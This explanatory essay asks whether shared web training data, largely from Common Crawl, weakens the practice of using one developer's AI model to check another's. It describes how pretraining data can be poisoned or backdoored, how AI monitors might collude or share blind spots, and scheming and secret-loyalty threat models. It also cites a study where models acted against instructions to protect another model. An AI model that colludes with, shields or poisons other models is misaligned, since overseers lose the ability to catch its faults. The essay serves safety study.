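# Shared Pretraining Data and Correlated Hidden Dispositions in AI Models from Different Developers

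## What a hidden disposition is, and how developers come to train on the same text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and many other organisations train such models. People who worry that one developer's model has an unnoticed fault often propose using another developer's model to check it, for example by having the second model review the first one's code or answer the same question on its own. This only helps if the two models go wrong on different occasions. There is reason to doubt that they do, because developers take much of their training text from the same public web, and in some cases from the same files.

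A hidden disposition is a model's tendency to behave in an unwanted way that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. How one gets into a model, and how it might get into several models at once, depends on how developers make models.

### From web page to assistant

The work starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Much of what it saves is unwanted, including menus, error messages, duplicates, hate speech and pornography. Developers therefore run the pages through a curation pipeline, a series of automatic steps that produces the pretraining corpus, which is the text the model learns from.

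*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) details one such pipeline, used to build Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit that publishes its training data. An extraction tool reduces each page to plain text, dropping navigation and boilerplate. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted addresses and pages whose length, word lengths, share of symbols or amount of repetition is abnormal. A language classifier keeps a page only if it gives English a probability above 0.65, and another rule requires at least two very common English words. Next, a quality classifier scores each page and keeps those that score above the threshold for their topic. Deduplication removes copies.

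Someone has to decide what counts as good text before a classifier can select it. Baack describes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* how the research group EleutherAI did this for its Pile-CC corpus. Its standard was the text of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times by April 2020, and it kept crawled pages that were similar enough to that text. Reddit users' preferences therefore helped determine which text later models were trained on.

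The developer then pretrains the model on the corpus, which is the first and largest stage of training. The corpus is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. This sum does not depend on whether a sentence is true, who wrote it, or why, so each token of a comment posted to mislead counts as much as each token of an encyclopaedia entry.

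The corpus is too large for anyone to check by reading it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 to 36 trillion for the latest models with public documentation, which it lists as DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent through fine-tuning on example responses and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data for this stage of its Gemini 3 Pro models. Developers make much of this material for their own models. OpenAI, for example, has experienced professionals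 write up samples of real office work, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). So if two developers' models share something that came from data, it more likely came from pretraining. Problems from pretraining are also harder to fix, because getting rid of bad pretraining text may mean training the model again from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note.

### Planted and unintended dispositions

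Some hidden dispositions are planted deliberately, usually through data poisoning, which means placing text where it will enter training data in order to change how the resulting model behaves. Graf and colleagues wrote short passages that favoured one of two rival carmakers, Citroën and Renault, and mixed them into the pretraining text of small models, never at more than one token in a thousand. The models came to assign higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company. A person who asked such a model for advice on cars would see a normal, fluent answer and have no reason to suspect it. A planted disposition can be even harder to find if it is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. For instance, an attacker might make a model reply with nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears, and testers who never type the phrase will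 never see the behaviour.

Other dispositions arise from training without anyone intending them. To remove pornography from C4, an early and much-copied corpus, Google deleted every page containing a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. Baack reports that this also removed innocuous pages from gay and transgender communities. A model trained on the remaining text could well handle those subjects worse than others, and a general test of its abilities would be unlikely to detect the problem.

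In both cases, "hidden" means hidden from the tests that people have thought to run. Someone who plants a disposition can prepare for those tests and for the filters. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it. An unintended disposition has no one working to conceal it, but testers don't know to look for it.

### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

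The biggest reason developers share text is Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, which he feared would become a "monopoly of innovation" because of the data it held. Common Crawl has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. By early 2024 its archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). For most of its history, its main users were academic researchers.

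The archive covers only part of the web, and the sample is skewed. The crawler favours sites that many others link to, English is the most common language, and a growing number of large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The staff do not filter the content. They leave in hate speech, for example, because some researchers study it. Model developers have to filter the text themselves or use a version that someone else has filtered.

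GPT-3 made Common Crawl central to the field. Baack reports that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from the archive, and that most language models other developers had published by 2024 also relied heavily on filtered versions of it. These findings describe an earlier period, when developers were more willing to disclose their training data.

Several of the filtered versions have become standard goods. C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is Google's. The Pile, from EleutherAI, combines Pile-CC with smaller, hand-picked sources such as scientific papers. FineWeb comes from the company Hugging Face, DCLM from a large research collaboration, and Dolma from the Allen Institute. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia, which people often imagine as a mainstay of training data, makes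 up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. (These are shares of documents, not of tokens, and developers may draw on a small source many times over during training.)

Developers train on the same text mostly for convenience, but also because it lets them compare a new model with earlier ones trained on that text. When the BigScience project assembled a multilingual corpus in 2021 and 2022, one of its aims was to handle data better than the leading companies had. It still included a filtered Common Crawl, because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

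Developers can avoid training on the same text as others, up to a point. Langlais and colleagues built a corpus from public-domain and openly licensed material: government records, digitised books and newspapers, scientific papers and code. Less than 2% of pages overlapped when they compared it with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size. But the corpus, the largest of its kind, contains only about 2 trillion tokens, a small fraction of what recent large models were trained on. A developer who needed that much text would have to find most of it elsewhere, and the web is the obvious source.

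### What the leading developers disclose

All of these corpora are open, so anyone can count what is in them, but the leading commercial developers do not publish theirs. Outsiders learn about those mainly through a recent European rule. Under the rule, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content on an official template, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *General FAQ*). According to the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2025), providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given medium, such as text or images.

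Some of the largest developers name Common Crawl as a source of training data. OpenAI does so for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does so for Claude Opus 5. Mistral AI (2026) includes it among the datasets behind its small model Ministral 3 8B. Google names no public dataset, and neither does Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) or xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). All of these companies except Mistral also describe their own crawlers and text that rivals may not have. For Google, the list below draws partly on the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

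| Developer and model | Public dataset named | Own crawler | Other sources of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | GPTBot | Partners' data, data from ChatGPT and Codex users, synthetic text |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | ClaudeBot | Licensed text, chats that users allow it to use, physical texts, synthetic text |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | None | Google's common crawlers | Licensed data, chats with Gemini, synthetic text |
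| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Meta's crawlers | Public Facebook and Instagram posts, licensed data, synthetic text |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | None | xAI Web Crawler | Licensed text, social media posts, conversations with Grok, synthetic text |

The table leaves unclear how much Common Crawl data Google, Meta and xAI used. If they applied the 3% rule strictly, Common Crawl is at most a minor part of the public data they used, but they may have filled in the form loosely. Under "large publicly available datasets", xAI wrote only that its primary source is public material from the internet, which would cover Common Crawl and nearly any other public web data.

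Even the companies that name Common Crawl usually don't say how much of it they used or which version. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the template has developers report whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it, and that no outside auditor checks the answers. A developer whose corpus is half Common Crawl could give the same answer as one whose corpus is a twentieth Common Crawl. The archive is released in dated instalments, but the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the summaries, found that most providers name it without giving the version. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none of the providers lists the websites its own crawler visits. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries,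 and it includes another 46 models for which the lab believes a summary is due but could not find one.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek now appears on that tally, with a near-bottom grade. DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes one of the two main categories of pretraining data as publicly available information on the internet. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no information on how the company acquires its data, though it noted that the documentation for an earlier math model mentions Common Crawl.

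Outsiders therefore have to infer that the leading developers' training data overlaps. Some overlap is close to certain, since at least three of the developers use the same archive and all of them collect public web pages. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the overlap is for any given pair.

### Three degrees of sharing

"Training on the same data" can describe quite different situations. They differ in how many decisions, made by different people, determine whether a web page ends up in the training data of two models.

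Two developers can train on the same files. Everyone who downloads C4 or FineWeb gets the same documents, with the same filtering mistakes. Once one crawler finds a page and one pipeline accepts it, the page is in every copy. According to Baack, academic groups and smaller developers more often reuse or recreate an existing filtered dataset than devise a new one.

Developers can also start from the same source pages and filter them differently, as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 do. Each is a separate data recipe, meaning a particular corpus with its own choices about filtering, deduplication and mixing, so one may keep a page that another drops. OpenAI and Anthropic probably also fit this pattern for the text they take from Common Crawl, since both describe doing their own filtering. The recipes are not fully independent, however. Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text from pages,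 so a passage that this program drops is missing from both. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a random page would have about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a corpus that uses Dolma 3's filters. The chance would be different for another pipeline.

The loosest form of sharing is crawling the same public web separately. GPTBot and ClaudeBot may both visit a page on different days, and the two companies then put their copies through unrelated pipelines. Whether the results are alike depends on where the crawlers go, and there are only hints about that. OpenAI describes its most relevant sites as research, patent and technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. xAI gives almost the same list, in almost the same order and wording. OpenAI's and xAI's crawlers may visit similar sites, but the similarity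 could equally be due to the people who filled in the forms.

Site owners can affect how much separate crawls differ, because they can block one crawler by name and admit another. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of the text in C4. Facebook blocks Common Crawl, while Meta trains on public Facebook posts, so Meta's models are trained on a large body of writing that is mostly missing from the data of a rival that relies on Common Crawl. Synthetic text can instead make training data more similar. Most developers generate it with their own models, which should make their corpora differ, but OpenAI also uses third-party models, and one developer's model can then shape another's even if the two share no web pages.

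## The view that models from several developers protect against one another's faults

People who want one developer's model to check another's rely on differences in how the companies train their models, and rarely claim that the models learned from unrelated text. Each company filters its own data, post-trains on its own examples and rewards, and makes its own mistakes. If those differences are large enough, a hidden disposition in one model will usually be missing from another, and a group of models could be safer than any one of them.

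### Drexler's argument

The fullest version of this view comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. He set it out in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and reprinted the core of it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was already urging him to publish the idea around 1990.

Drexler starts from the familiar worry that a superintelligent system, asked a hard question about AI safety or anything else, might answer deceptively to pursue a goal of its own. A second system could check the answers, but the two might collude. Drexler thinks many people give up on using a second system too early because they assume collusion is inevitable. He argues that it depends on the systems' circumstances, most of which people choose when they set the systems up. He lists six conditions that make collusion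 easier and six opposites that make it harder. The last column below, which is not part of his list, marks which conditions depend on the systems being different from one another.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Depends on diversity? |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Partly: extra copies of one model add little |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless all take part | Partly: some system has to be different enough to refuse |
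| Similar systems, with shared histories and objectives | Diverse systems, with different histories or opposed objectives | Yes |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | No |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions, little visibility | No |
| Common knowledge of all of the above | No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Partly: it depends on what each system learned in training |

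Drexler argues that the conditions in the middle column take little extra effort to meet, because anyone who wants good answers would already ask several systems for proposals and have several critics look for mistakes, "any one of which might disrupt deceptive collusion". In his arrangement, some models compete to draft plans, others point out problems to the humans who choose between the plans, specialised agents carry out the work, and further systems monitor budgets and rules. Nobody has to trust any single system, and Drexler calls trustworthiness an "emergent property" of the whole. He expects partial success at aligning individual systems to achieve more when people combine them this way.

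Drexler argues that people can build a safe arrangement, which leaves open that many arrangements would be unsafe. His argument also assumes that developers can control what information reaches a system during its development and use, which fits current practice poorly. Two models from rival developers, each pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text, were probably both trained on a good deal of writing about how humans plan to supervise AI, perhaps including Drexler's essays. By his standard, the two models have a partly shared history even if their post-training had nothing in common.

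*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of some of his conditions in a simulated market. Language models acted as competing sellers and repeatedly set prices without communicating. Two sellers instructed to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, a sign of tacit collusion. Differences in objectives and information weakened the collusion. The figure fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. With five long-run sellers, it was only 3%. These results fit the list fairly well, with two exceptions. Three sellers colluded more than two did, raising prices by 36%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely mattered (21%), because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The main experiments used versions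 of a single model, DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show how much a difference in developer would matter.

### Harms that need one bad model and harms that need all of them

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a company that has several models and cannot rule out that any given one is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people overseeing it. The company could run many copies of the model it trusts most, in which case probably all of them scheme or none do. Or it could run a mixture, which would probably include both schemers and honest models. One way to get a mixture is to use models from several developers, which the post says "likely have less correlated failure modes than models from the same lab". The post gives no measurements to support this expectation.

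Whether a mixture is better depends on the kind of harm. A single sound model can prevent some harms even if most of the others are bad. It can point out a backdoor trigger in code that the other models passed as safe, report that they are plotting, or reveal abilities they were concealing. Other harms require only one bad model, which might leak secrets, copy itself to an outside server or corrupt the training data of later models. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* favours mixing because it judges that one good model is more likely to be enough for safety than one bad model is to be enough for catastrophe. It concedes that leaks, blackmail and sabotaged research are strong considerations against mixing.

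Suppose that each of four models has a 10% chance of a serious hidden disposition, and that these chances are independent, so learning about one model doesn't change the odds for the others. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. The chance that all four have such a disposition is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the four were instead copies of a single model, they would all have the disposition or all lack it, so both chances would be 10%.

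| The harm happens if a serious hidden disposition is in | Four copies of one model | Four independent models |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the four | 10% | 34% |
| at least two | 10% | 5.2% |
| at least three | 10% | 0.37% |
| all four | 10% | 0.01% |

Mixing models makes faults less likely to coincide, but the average number of faulty models is 0.4 in both columns. Mixing therefore cuts the risk of a harm that needs all four models to be faulty by a factor of a thousand, and more than triples the risk of a harm that needs only one. If four models review a software change and any of them can block it, sabotage gets through only when all four let it pass, so the bottom row applies. The top row applies if each of the four has access to a company's secrets, and the company would then be safer with copies of one model.

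The bottom row may even overstate the risk, since it counts any four serious dispositions, including unrelated ones that might not combine to cause a disaster. But the thousandfold reduction depends entirely on assuming that the dispositions arise independently, and a common cause such as shared training text could eliminate most of that reduction.

### Checking across developers in practice

There is some direct evidence that a different model makes a better checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge and then judge one another's answers. They measured what a checker adds as

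gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The more similar the checker's solutions were to those of the model that gave a wrong answer, the more likely the checker was to accept that answer. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at catching their own errors and better at catching those of models from other families.

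However, the study does not define a "family" by developer. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as two families although Alibaba made both, and a model before post-training counts as a different family from the same model afterwards. The faults were also ordinary wrong answers, with nothing concealed. The study gives good reason to prefer a checker that differs from the model it checks, but little evidence about how much models from separate developers differ.

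In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, relaxing some external safeguards so that the tests could run. The aim, according to OpenAI (2025), was to find gaps "that might otherwise be missed". OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models did best at keeping to a system's standing instructions when a user pushed against them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, and every model did unusually well or badly on particular tests. The models' weaknesses were in different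 places, which is roughly what someone who favours mixing models would hope for.

Anthropic published its half of the exchange the same month. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed drug-making instructions.

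The protection here came from a second group of people with different tests, and it didn't require one model to judge another. A second group helps most with unintended dispositions. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests on whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior" as useful additions to its own. But it also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so the exchange seems to have confirmed more known problems than it revealed new ones. The exchange would have helped much less against a planted backdoor, because a rival's testers don't know the trigger either.

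### The objection that capable systems would cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think the approach is hopeless. Their book's website answers the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* with "If the AIs get smart enough to matter, they likely collude." They compare the plan to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. At first the sociopaths are split into warring factions and the children pay informers from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths realise that they can take the chest.

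The analogy rests on an argument about incentives. If several systems would each get more of what they want by working together than by informing on one another, and they are much cleverer than the people in charge, one should expect them to find a way to cooperate. Training them separately does not remove the incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the incentive would be strongest at the worst time, when humans are close to having an aligned superintelligence and the misaligned systems helping them are about to lose their last chance at power. They also think that each extra checker brings new ways to fail, because it must be clever enough to see through the others' tricks but not clever enough to betray its overseers.

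Drexler had this case in mind. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence, and answers with the conditions listed above. The disagreement is about whether people could keep those conditions in place. Drexler treats the channels, roles and information each system gets as the designers' choices. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to find a route the designers overlooked, and they don't think humanity would get a second try.

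Experiments with existing models have tested part of this, whether separately trained models can coordinate without first agreeing how. Until recently, models were bad at it. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz in which models could break a rule against sharing answers by using a wiki. The wiki had no index, so a model had to guess the exact title under which another had written. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the same title with probability 0.64, two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with probability 0.30, and one copy of each with probability 0.054. Groups that mixed the two models shared fewer answers than one would expect from averaging the unmixed groups.

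Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found similar clashes in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one game, a player sees a cat or a dog and can tell the other player which it was only by switching a light on or leaving it off. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took that to mean a dog. Each model treated its own convention as the usual or natural one, and they lost points that a safe alternative would have guaranteed.

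Newer models do much better, at least when they have time to experiment. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would play cooperative games well with an unknown partner. The models could test a program only against itself. In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.5 points when paired with themselves and 7.3 when paired with programs from separate runs. They were also compatible with programs written by other developers' models. These models had been told to cooperate and had nothing to hide, so the result is evidence that they can coordinate, not that they are willing to work against an overseer. There is some evidence of willingness in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), where models from several developers acted against their instructions to protect another model,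 though nobody had asked them to. Mismatched conventions therefore look like an unreliable safeguard as models improve, and protection would have to depend more on Drexler's other conditions.

Collusion is a different problem from a fault that two models share because of their data. To collude, systems need something to gain, some expectation about what the others will do, and enough skill to act on it. A shared fault needs none of these. Suppose two models learned from the same flawed programming tutorials that an insecure way of storing passwords is fine. One writes code that uses it, and the other approves the code. Neither model is deceiving anyone, and each would have done the same if the other had never existed.

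Collusion and shared blind spots also need different remedies. Cutting the channels between two models makes collusion harder but doesn't remove a shared blind spot. Rewarding models for reporting each other doesn't help with a shared blind spot either, because the checker sees nothing to report. Training them on different text would help, but two capable systems with a common interest could still collude. The two problems may also overlap. Copies in the wiki experiment found each other because they had the same habits in naming pages, and models pretrained on similar text may share more such habits, which would make it easier for them to collude if they ever had a reason to.

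## The view that shared training data undoes that protection

Checking one developer's model with another's works best if their faults arise independently. The opposing view is that many faults have a common cause, which makes otherwise separate systems fail together, and that pretraining text is one such cause. On this view, a company that adds a rival's model to its review process gets less protection than it expects, even if the two models cannot communicate and have no reason to collude.

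### From shared text to a shared fault

The argument runs differently for planted and unintended dispositions. In the planted chain, four things have to happen:

1. Someone places text on the public web in order to change how models behave.
2. The text gets into several developers' pretraining corpora, past each one's curation pipeline.
3. Each model learns the intended behaviour from the text, although the models differ in size, data recipe and training method.
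4. Each developer's post-training leaves the behaviour in place.

Anyone can take the first step, and some sites that developers value are open to editing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of an early version of the Dolma corpus. The other steps have to succeed separately at each developer. If a text had an independent 50% chance of getting through steps 2 to 4 at each of four developers, it would get through at all four only one time in sixteen.

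The unintended chain needs no attacker:

1. Developers pretrain on much of the same ordinary text.
2. The text gives their models a common pretraining prior, which is the behaviour a model falls back on where post-training did not teach it otherwise.
3. The developers' post-training has a common gap, so the models fall back on that behaviour in the same situations.

In the earlier example of flawed tutorials on storing passwords, step 1 holds if both developers' corpora contain plenty of them, step 2 if both models then tend to write the insecure code, and step 3 if neither developer trained that tendency away. If one developer did, step 3 fails, and that developer's model could catch the other model's mistake.

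Differences in filtering probably do more to stop poison than to stop common habits. A pipeline that discarded a random half of all web pages would have an even chance of losing a passage that appears on only one page. It would also discard half of the bad tutorials and half of the good ones, so the model would still train on the same mixture.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg.

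Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference books, because separate companies might well use the same ones. Then they ran every program on a million random test cases.

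Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common education at one of them doesn't explain this.

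Some of the shared faults came from misconceptions. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times, so two systems can have the same fault and still mostly fail on different occasions.

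The experiment shows that separate work does not guarantee independent failures, but it doesn't show that shared reference books caused the shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If testing has the same effect on language models, the faults that survive a developer's safety tests will disproportionately be ones that other developers' models also have.

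Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result, which came from one problem and from programs of at most about a thousand lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not say that the method fails. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

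Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption where failures must be as rare as life-critical software requires. The question has become practical again because AI has made programs cheap to write, whereas N versions used to cost about N times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. If language models write all the versions, their training text takes the place of the students' reference books.

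### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where fields planted with a single crop are vulnerable to a single disease. The usual worry is that all the decision-makers will fail at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

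In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, who is less accurate but independent, or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, the combined quality of their hires is lower than if both had used their own evaluators.

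This happens because an independent ranking has value of its own. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already taken that person. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second. The algorithm's extra accuracy can make up for this loss for a single firm, but neither firm counts the harm it does to the other by picking more accurately and leaving a worse pool behind.

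Developers who choose a popular corpus because it gives good results may be in a similar position, since each gets a better model while everyone loses some independent judgement. The analogy is loose, because the firms in the hiring model share an entire algorithm and compete for the same people. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how bad the loss could be in other models.

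Developers' models share training text more often than they share a whole algorithm, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested that case directly. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from common parts will tend to fail the same people. They measure this with

H = P(all models fail) / [P(model 1 fails) × … × P(model k fails)],

which is 1 if the failures are independent and higher if the models fail together more often than that.

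In one set of experiments, they trained small models to make predictions about people from three datasets, including German credit records and US census responses. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a different random sample. Using the same records usually raised H but hardly changed the average error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

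The gap between the two conditions closed as the samples grew, because large random samples from one population are very similar. This suggests that two huge, separate crawls of the web could give models nearly the same habits as a single shared file would. However, the experiment used small models trained on tables of personal data, so it is weak evidence about language models.

Sharing a base model, a pretrained model that developers adapt for particular uses, had mixed effects on whether models failed together. With the language model RoBERTa, failures coincided most when Bommasani and colleagues left the base unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Failures coincided less after fine-tuning, and changing under 0.1% of the base's parameters reduced the overlap about as much as changing all of them. With photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base failed together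 less than models trained from scratch on those photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the base's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the small dataset. These results give some hope that different post-training can make models that began alike fail less alike, and they are a reason not to assume that more shared data always means more shared failures.

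### How much a common cause matters

Even a modest common cause can remove most of the benefit of using several developers. Suppose again that each of four models has a 10% chance of a serious hidden disposition, but that a fifth of this risk comes from a shared source that affects every model or none. Write c for the chance that the shared source strikes, here 0.02, and q for each model's chance of getting the disposition in some other way. Since a model escapes only if it escapes both,

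0.9 = (1 − c)(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.082.

For n models, the two chances that matter are

P(all affected) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ and P(at least one affected) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Number of developers | All affected, if independent | All affected, with shared source | At least one affected, if independent | At least one affected, with shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 19% | 17% |
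| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 34% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.0% | 57% | 50% |

With four developers, the chance that all the models are affected is about 0.02, which is about 200 times the independent figure (H ≈ 200). Adding four more developers barely lowers that chance, because it can't fall below c. The shared part of the risk is set at a fifth only for illustration. Even if it were a hundredth, the chance that all four models are affected would be about eleven times the independent figure.

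Four developers remain safer than four copies of one model, but by a factor of five instead of a thousand.

Correlation between the models' faults raises the risk only where one sound model would have been enough to prevent harm, as when any of four reviewers can block a sabotaged software change. Where one faulty model is enough to cause harm, as with leaked secrets, the shared source slightly lowers the risk, from 34% to 30%, because the faults are concentrated in fewer cases and more cases have no faulty model.

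These figures assume that the shared source, when present, affects every model. Suppose it is present twice as often but takes hold in each model only half the time. Each model's own risk stays at 10%, but the chance that all four are affected drops from 2% to about 0.35%. With eight developers, it drops to about 0.03%. Both chances are still far higher than they would be if the models were independent, but adding developers reduces the risk again. The amount of protection left therefore depends on how reliably the later steps of each chain succeed across developers.

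### Secret loyalties

Some research focuses on one kind of planted disposition, secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or an AI company executive, and the people who run, audit or use it have not been told. The cases described in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* range from a model that takes a fixed action when it meets a narrow trigger, much like a backdoor, to one that judges for itself in every situation how best to serve that actor.

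Little of this literature considers several developers at once, and the part that does is mostly reassuring. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are "uncorrelated across labs". If Anthropic's model is secretly loyal to someone, OpenAI's probably isn't loyal to the same person, because one person is unlikely to infiltrate every leading company. If a government suspected one model, it could give the same problem to several companies' models and investigate any discrepancies.

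According to the post, such checks would help less when the fault is ordinary misalignment. Every company will fail at aligning AI if it is extremely hard and succeed if it is easy, so one company's model would be a good check on another's only at intermediate difficulty. The common cause here is the difficulty of the task, as in one of Knight and Leveson's explanations, and different training data would not remove it. The post describes such checks as more promising against secret loyalties, with two exceptions. A single actor might compromise every company. One company might also pull so far ahead that no comparable model is left to check its own, which the post describes as more likely than not.

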